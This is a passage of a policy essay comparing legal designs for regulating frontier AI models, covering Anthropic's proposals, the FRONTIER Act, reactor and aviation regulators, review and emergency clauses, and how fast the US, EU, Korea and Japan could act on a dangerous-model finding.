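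The October draft dropped much of this. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define a safe model. Because the draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could have made the rules stricter. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

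On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation that go well beyond the October draft:

- Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, training or internal use through a defined administrative process.
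- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.
- Legislation would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit might be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The shorter wait makes sense for a company that would lose ground by waiting alone, which is a fair argument for a law that binds everyone. But Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks even 60 to 90 days would let the industry get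 dangerously close to the line.

Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, which contradicts the October draft, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI liked much of the essay, but noted that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. He proposed that somebody write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether the company backs it.

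Anthropic's interests are mixed. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its shares, listed weeks before the essay, rose about 9 percent on the day the essay appeared, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Investors evidently did not expect the principles to ruin the company. The Commerce Department's letter in June also gave Anthropic a strong reason to want limits on officials.

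Its support could matter in January, when Democrats take over both chambers with 56 senators and at least 259 representatives (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). President Trump may well veto a strict bill. If every member votes, overriding him takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 more senators and up to 31 more representatives.

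### Who else could do it?

Britain relies mainly on existing regulators in medicines, finance, communications and other sectors to oversee AI. These regulators know their fields and can act without a new agency, but they have little power over how a developer trains or secures a general-purpose model, as in Japan. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models, but the law doesn't require developers to cooperate.

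On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee has no products to sell, but it was examining AI's effects on human rights generally. A regulator with that remit would spend much of its time on matters such as discrimination and privacy, so it would need a protected team for frontier AI. A week earlier, the government's update on AI policy had listed no frontier AI bill.

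California legislators have considered private auditors. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct, but enrolment would not show whether an auditor is competent.

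Private audit firms can hire specialists faster than a ministry can, but their income comes from the companies they audit. Bullock, whom Hashim quotes, expects self-certified auditors to compete on "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this can be fixed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three colleagues, covers 473 polluting factories that had to hire private auditors. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers but let developers choose and pay them. Having the regulator assign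 them instead would be a small change to the bill, though the assignment could not be very random with only a few qualified firms.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no regulator behind it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It still has some value until Congress acts, because it arrived quickly and covers companies that had resisted other commitments. But companies can deliver less than they promise. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised access for embedded evaluators, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reports that they let evaluators in but withhold some of the promised access, partly to protect intellectual property.

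Another option is to do without a regulator for a few years. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal from October 2025, would rely on lawsuits and require developers to publish their approach to safety. Lawsuits work quite well for faulty products but badly for a catastrophe whose damage would exceed everything the developer owns, because the victims could never collect.

### What happened with reactors and aircraft

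The United States has already tried separating the promoter of a technology from its regulator. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the presidential commission that investigated found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. Most of the NRC's regulatory staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission.

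The NRC's later record is mixed. In late 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner asked for more time and the NRC agreed to February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had agreed to the delay in large part to spare the company money, even though the promotional agency had by then been gone for 27 years.

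At other times the NRC has been slow. NuScale, which develops small reactors, applied for design approval at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. The company says the application cost more than $500 million to prepare. If an AI regulator took six years to review a model, the model would be obsolete long before it was approved.

Private inspection has worked better in nuclear power than critics of auditors might expect. After the Three Mile Island accident, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects members' plants and shares lessons from mistakes. Its judgements can affect members' insurance, and the NRC backs it with the power to close a plant. The operators also knew that another accident anywhere could destroy the industry. AI developers have some of the same motive after the summer of 2026, but they compete with one another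 far more than power companies do.

Anthropic's preferred example is aviation, which is a good one in many respects. American airlines had no major crash between February 2009 and January 2025. But the FAA leaves most of the detailed certification work to people outside the agency, many of them manufacturers' employees. Boeing employees approved much of the 737 MAX on the agency's behalf, and Boeing misled FAA specialists about a flight-control program that could push the plane's nose down. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

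The months between those crashes are the most worrying part for a frontier regulator. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA had the expertise, data and power to ground the plane, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, after China and most of Europe had done so.

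In 1996 Congress had removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation, so a statutory conflict of missions can't explain the decision. The agency depended on Boeing for information and had worked closely with it for decades. After the crashes, Congress made the FAA approve the individual company employees who do work on its behalf. Evaluators embedded in AI companies should answer to the regulator from the start and be reassigned every few years, as the NRC's resident inspectors must be.

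Aviation also has a separate accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board. It can't regulate anyone, so it has little to lose by criticising the FAA. If a similar body had existed for AI, it could have investigated the Hugging Face break-in and told the public which safeguards had failed, whatever the Commerce Department thought of OpenAI.

### Staff, start-ups and the power to punish

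The staffing problem is smaller than it looks because there are so few companies. If six developers each release two models a year and each test takes 60 days, the regulator would test about two models at a time. A staff of 300 at an average of $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year, or $25 million per developer. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties start at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, and $25 million is less than 1 percent of that annual figure. Testing models used only inside the companies would add work, but the cost would remain modest.

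Pay is a harder problem, since the ordinary US federal scale stops just below $200,000 and a good researcher can earn several times that at a developer. The UK's AI Security Institute has nevertheless hired more than 100 technical staff at salaries far below the industry's. An American agency would probably still need an exemption from the pay scale, like those that bank regulators have.

Common Dreams reports a deeper objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do, so approval could give companies an official assurance of safety that the tests don't justify. They are right about the science, so a regulator should publish what it tested and how confident it is, rather than simply declare a model safe. But companies already release models on the strength of their own tests, which have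 the same limits and a worse conflict of interest.

Investors in small companies worry that regulation protects large ones. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), writing for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, argue that without start-ups a few rich incumbents would control the market. The firm invests in start-ups, but its concern is reasonable when a licence costs as much as NuScale's did. The same concern applies to Jayapal's framework, which would require even small AI companies to get a charter. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem because only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in recent AI spending has to hire a verifier. But like other rules based on company size, it could miss a small company with a dangerous model.

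The most serious objection is that an official who can stop a dangerous model can also punish a company the president dislikes. Bullock, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might limit rule-making and shutdown powers for this reason. Anthropic's draft addresses this by sending every case to a judge. But it requires the judge to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public, without mentioning the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use.

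The FRONTIER Act offers a better compromise. The Secretary could issue an order at once, but would then have to justify it at a fast hearing, and a court could review the result. The restrictions of June 2026 lasted 18 days, so a 45-day provisional order would have been long enough. The government would also have had to state what Anthropic needed to do to end the order.

These safeguards mainly protect companies from a Secretary who does too much. Under the bill, a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to report it to the Secretary, about as long as the attack on Hugging Face lasted. The summary does not mention any duty for the Secretary to respond. Congress could require a written reply within a few days. The Transportation Department already has to respond to the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations within 90 days.

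## Which clauses let a framework statute tighten in time?

A parliament can order a minister to review a threshold or answer a warning, but many such clauses have achieved nothing. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined 32 American efforts to revisit existing rules, most of them on health, safety or the environment. Only five met the paper's definition of planned adaptation, which requires a government to commit in advance to reconsidering a rule and to gather new evidence for the review.

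More than half of the cases were excluded because they had made no substantive changes to rules, or because nobody could confirm that they had happened. The excluded cases included six promises to review rules every two, three or five years. The highway safety agency studied how well its rules worked, but its staff knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result.

The five successes cover air quality, aircraft, medicines and two sets of nutrition standards. Outsiders such as Congress usually imposed planned adaptation on agencies, which seldom volunteered for it. *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (Bennear and Wiener, 2021), a draft report for a federal advisory body, likewise finds that agencies are more likely to carry out reviews that a statute requires. Yet 23 of the 47 statutory review clauses it lists leave the timing to the agency.

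### Duties and dates in the act

Minimum duties prevent a minister from making a safety law ineffective by notice. The legislature names the duties and the models they apply to, and the government may add to either but not subtract. In 1970, Congress similarly wrote into the Clean Air Act a 90 percent cut in two car exhaust pollutants by the 1975 model year. The EPA and Congress later postponed the deadline several times, but weaker interim limits applied, and most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. South Korea's Article 32 provides only half of this protection, because it fixes the duty but lets the government decide which models are covered.

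Legislators can also write the wrong thing into a statute. The EU's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by purpose, such as health care or policing, but ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had no single purpose. Schrepel (2026) argues in *Adaptive Regulation* that legislators could redesign the law only because they had not yet adopted it. The safest duties to write into a statute are those needed for any dangerous model, such as assessing risks, reporting incidents and answering the regulator's questions.

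A review date forces officials to look at the evidence again. Congress added five-year reviews of air quality standards as a last-minute detail in 1977, and they helped change both what the EPA measured and the limits it set. The agency began with visible smoke, then moved to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5, as research showed that the smallest did the most harm. Congress also paid for research for the coming reviews. Officials reviewing a compute threshold would need similar research, since they might conclude that compute is the wrong measure.

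Agencies often miss review dates. The EPA must review its standards for toxic air pollutants every eight years, but it issued the standard for paper mills in 1998 and revised it in 2012. Review clauses can also be badly drafted. Bennear and Wiener note that the one for renewable fuels sets no interval and refers to a subsection that does not exist.

Five years is the most common review interval in their list, which is far too long for a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls about 180-fold in five years, but less than threefold in one. A yearly review seems about right. The act should also set a default in case the minister misses the date, such as bringing the official evaluator's recommended threshold into effect.

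Dangerous models can appear between yearly reviews, so a defined capability finding should also trigger a review. The US Endangered Species Act has a similar trigger. Anyone can ask the government to protect a species, and officials should normally say within 90 days whether the request has substance and, if it does, decide within 12 months. But the law also lets them find that protection is justified and postpone it because other work takes priority. By 2011 about 250 species were waiting, some for more than twenty years. A trigger for frontier AI should not let officials postpone justified action in this way.

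### Emergency rules that lapse

A minister who has to act within days can't consult properly first, so the statute can let an emergency rule take effect at once and lapse unless somebody confirms it. Under English public health law, for example, the rules for the first Covid lockdown applied from 26 March 2020 and would have expired after 28 sitting days without Parliament's approval. The House of Commons voted on them on 4 May. But confirmation can become a formality. Later that year, members sometimes debated rules that ministers had already replaced.

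In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. He thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, because lawmakers can use what they have learned when they vote again. Congress renewed most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act, a 2001 counterterrorism law, but let a ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004.

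Kysar (2011) disputes the benefit, arguing that expiry dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find her argument compelling for tax law but think she applies it too widely. A finding about an AI model seems closer to Gersen's case, because testers can learn a lot in two months.

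The more serious risk is that opponents of an emergency AI rule wait for it to expire. According to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, renewal depends on the permanent policy that applies after expiry and on whether key legislators can accept it, rather than on the temporary policy. If no rule applies after expiry, legislators who want no rule only have to avoid a vote. The act should therefore make its minimum duties apply when the emergency rule expires, and guarantee a vote before that date.

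### Making it harder to loosen

Korean procedure slightly favours loosening rules, because a ministry needs a regulatory review to strengthen a rule but not to relax one. A statute can favour tightening instead. American energy-efficiency law, for example, forbids the Department of Energy to weaken a standard for household appliances once it has set one. In January 2001 the department raised the minimum efficiency rating for central air conditioners from 10 to 13. The next administration tried to lower it to 12, but a federal appeals court blocked the change in 2004.

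In 2020 the department found another way, creating a new class of dishwashers with a normal cycle of an hour or less and setting no efficiency limit for it. Korea's ministry could similarly weaken a protected compute threshold by adding a criterion that excludes most models. The stricter procedure therefore has to cover definitions, extra criteria and pauses in enforcement as well as the threshold itself.

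A framework statute also has to require officials to monitor individual exemptions. The Endangered Species Act forbids harming listed animals, but lets developers do some harm under a conservation plan that officials are supposed to adjust as they learn. *Can Regulation Evolve?*, a study of that programme, found that a few plans worked well but that the programme largely produced ill-considered private agreements that evaded the ban. The programme was meant to be an experiment, but officials never monitored it as one.

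An absolute ban on loosening the rules would be unwise for frontier AI. A milder clause would let the minister tighten them by notice, but loosen them only after a full comment period, a published opinion from the official evaluator and a chance for parliament to object.

### Reasons, and a right to challenge inaction

If a minister does nothing, there is no decision to challenge unless the act requires a written one. Since 1946, American law has let interested groups ask an agency to change a rule, and the agency has to explain a refusal. This process is useful but slow. Campaigners asked the EPA in 1999 to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected the agency's reasons for refusing, and the first limits came in 2010.

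South Korea's rules on disabled access to shops are an uncomfortably close precedent for its frontier AI rules. An act required shops to be accessible to disabled people, but a 1998 decree limited the duty to shops of at least 300 square metres, which left out well over nine in ten convenience stores. The government did not change the threshold until 2022. In December 2024 the Supreme Court held that leaving the decree unchanged for so long was unlawful, and awarded two plaintiffs 100,000 won (about US$70) each.

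So a Korean court will, in an extreme case, rule against a government that lets a threshold in a decree defeat the purpose of an act. But the ruling came after the government had changed the decree, and the plaintiffs could show they had been shut out of shops. Few people could show a comparable injury from an untested AI model. The AI act would have to give somebody standing, perhaps the National Human Rights Commission or a group of legislators, and require the minister to answer within weeks.

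### Evidence, questions and fines

In all five of the successful cases that McCray and colleagues identify, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who change the rule. Congress separated America's transport accident investigators from the Transportation Department in 1975, after cargo doors had failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics said that the aviation regulator had resisted the investigators' advice. Authorities have since adopted more than 80 percent of the investigators' recommendations. An AI evaluator needs the same independence from the ministry, a right to publish its findings, and access to models before and after release.

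Ministers can still weaken an evaluator without changing its legal status. In 2018 the EPA dismissed a panel of outside scientists in the middle of a review of particle pollution. The nutrition reviews slowed when their regular funding ended, and now go ahead only when several sponsors agree to pay. A multi-year budget and fixed terms for senior evaluators would help. So would public computing capacity, which, as Prabhakar and colleagues note, lets a government support independent testing directly.

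The power to compel companies to provide information can give a regulator evidence that outside tests miss. For decades the US Food and Drug Administration learned about the side effects of approved drugs largely from doctors' reports. As McCray and colleagues explain, a doctor had to suspect the drug, doubt their own prescription and find time to write. In 2007, after the scandal over the painkiller Vioxx, Congress let the agency order companies to study drugs already on sale. Companies have finished some of those studies late, and an AI developer could also answer slowly or send thousands of useless pages. The power therefore needs deadlines, daily fines and staff who can understand the answers.

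The size of the fine matters because a developer may find it cheaper to pay than to comply. South Korea's privacy law already ties fines to turnover, with a maximum of 3 percent since 2023. In August 2025 the privacy regulator fined SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, about 134.8 billion won over a data leak, nearly 4,500 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act.

Large fines bring long lawsuits. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel 1.06 billion euros in 2009, and a court annulled the fine in 2022. A maximum fine based only on a percentage of revenue also does little to deter a young company with a powerful model and hardly any revenue, so the act needs to set the maximum at a percentage of revenue or a fixed amount, whichever is higher, as the EU does.

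### One finding, four governments

Suppose that in December 2026 an official evaluator reports that a model already on sale gives amateurs serious help in breaking into company networks. An American developer trained the model with 2 x 10^26 FLOP and sells access in South Korea, Japan, Europe and the United States, but has not published the weights. The times in the table run from the day of the report. All except the American one are estimates based on the procedures and the officials' past conduct. The row for the proposed Japanese law assumes that the Diet has already passed it.

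| System | First binding step | Shortest lawful time | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Ministry confirms that the model is high-performance AI | One or two weeks (estimate); one or two months if it must change the notice first | Enforcement pause, and a ministry unwilling to slow the industry |
| Japan today | None under the AI Promotion Act without a new law | About eight months (estimate) | No delegated power |
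| Japan as proposed | Demand for a report, with a penalty for refusal | A few days (estimate); one or two months for an order | A recommendation has to come first, and the provider can plead a good reason |
| European Union | Compulsory request for information | A few days (estimate); one to three months for a restriction | The Commission needs access to the model and a case that survives in court |
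| United States, Commerce Department | Export control letter | Hours, as in June 2026 | Doubtful legal basis, and no direct effect on American users |

In Korea, the evaluator's report might be enough to show that the model meets the existing criteria, since it exceeds the compute threshold and could plainly do widespread harm. But under the draft notice, the developer's first results would not be due until three months after confirmation, and the ministry would have to investigate and find a breach before it could order a correction. Four months is a reasonable estimate for that order. The ministry could move sooner if it decided that the developer had already neglected the risk, and its pause allows investigations where there is serious national harm.

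The ministry might also be able to use an older Korean law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which provides for an "emergency shutdown" of AI services (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). But that power seems to be meant for urgent danger to people, so the ministry might not be able to use it until an attack had hit a hospital or a power station.

Japan's government could ask the developer for information on the first day, but the developer could decline. A new law would take an estimated eight months, assuming the planned amendment moves as fast as the 2025 act did. Once that amendment is in force, ministers could compel answers within days. Making the guidelines stricter would normally require a public consultation first, so it would be quicker to recommend a specific fix under the existing guidelines.

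The EU does not have to change any rule, because the model was trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP and its developer already has to meet the safety duties. How quickly the EU acted would depend on the AI Office, which sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began.

The American letter is by far the fastest step. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply in June, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. But the letter restricted American users only because the company couldn't separate them from foreigners. A developer that checked its users' nationality could keep serving Americans, including hackers.

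The results change if the developer used 5 x 10^25 FLOP. The EU would still cover the model automatically, but Korea's government would have to lower the threshold by decree before Article 32 could apply, which would take at least two months. So how quickly a government can change its rules matters less than whether the model is already covered when the finding arrives. A trigger clause would give Korea that coverage by putting any model with such a finding into the category after 14 days, whatever its size, unless the minister published reasons against it. The duties would then apply even if the minister did nothing.

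Even a prompt order may not stop the harm. Perez used two language models to code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213. In about 80 percent of those, nobody had stopped the system, though automated coding makes that figure rough. He also surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI. Only seven contain binding duties about stopping a system, and none of those fully sets out when it may start again. After the June order, Anthropic restored access in stages, reaching all users on 1 July after it had trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated attack. An emergency order could include a similar condition for restoring access when it is issued.

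### What if the stricter rule is wrong?

A law that tightens easily and loosens slowly will keep some bad rules. Schrepel warns that a framework that permits only tightening risks over-regulation, while one that permits only relaxation may lead to capture. In 1958, for example, the US Congress banned any amount of a food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. When rats fed large doses of the sweetener saccharin developed tumours, the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban it in 1977. Congress blocked the ban with a temporary law, which it renewed repeatedly, and required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that the tumours came from a process particular to rats, and the label requirement ended in 2000.

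An evaluator of AI models could easily make the same kind of mistake, because laboratory tests may exaggerate what criminals can do with a model. Stability also has value in itself. McCray and colleagues suggest that an agency can look weak if it keeps changing its mind, and that a rule that may soon be softened is hard to enforce. Bennear and Wiener add that companies might delay complying in the hope that the next review will relax the rule.

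These are good reasons to vary the bias with the cost of the measure. Suppose that a finding has probability p of being right, that a dangerous model would do harm h each month, and that a measure costs c each month and prevents the harm completely. The measure is worth taking if

p × h > c

Suppose a measure would prevent $600 million of harm a month if the finding behind it is right. A reporting duty that costs $6 million a month is then justified when the finding has more than a 1 percent chance of being right, while withdrawing the model, at $300 million a month, is justified only above 50 percent. These figures are invented, but reporting does cost much less than withdrawal. A statute can therefore let officials require tests and reports on weak evidence, and demand much stronger evidence before they withdraw a model.

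Mistaken rules would last even without any bias. Gaudet and Marchant, in *Administrative Law Tools for More Adaptive and Responsive Regulation*, describe American agencies as slow both to adopt rules and to revise outdated ones. Under the clauses described here, an emergency rule would expire, the yearly review would cover strict rules as well as lax ones, and a developer with contrary evidence could demand a written answer. Officials had no such way to correct the mistake Congress made in the saccharin law, so Congress had to keep suspending it.
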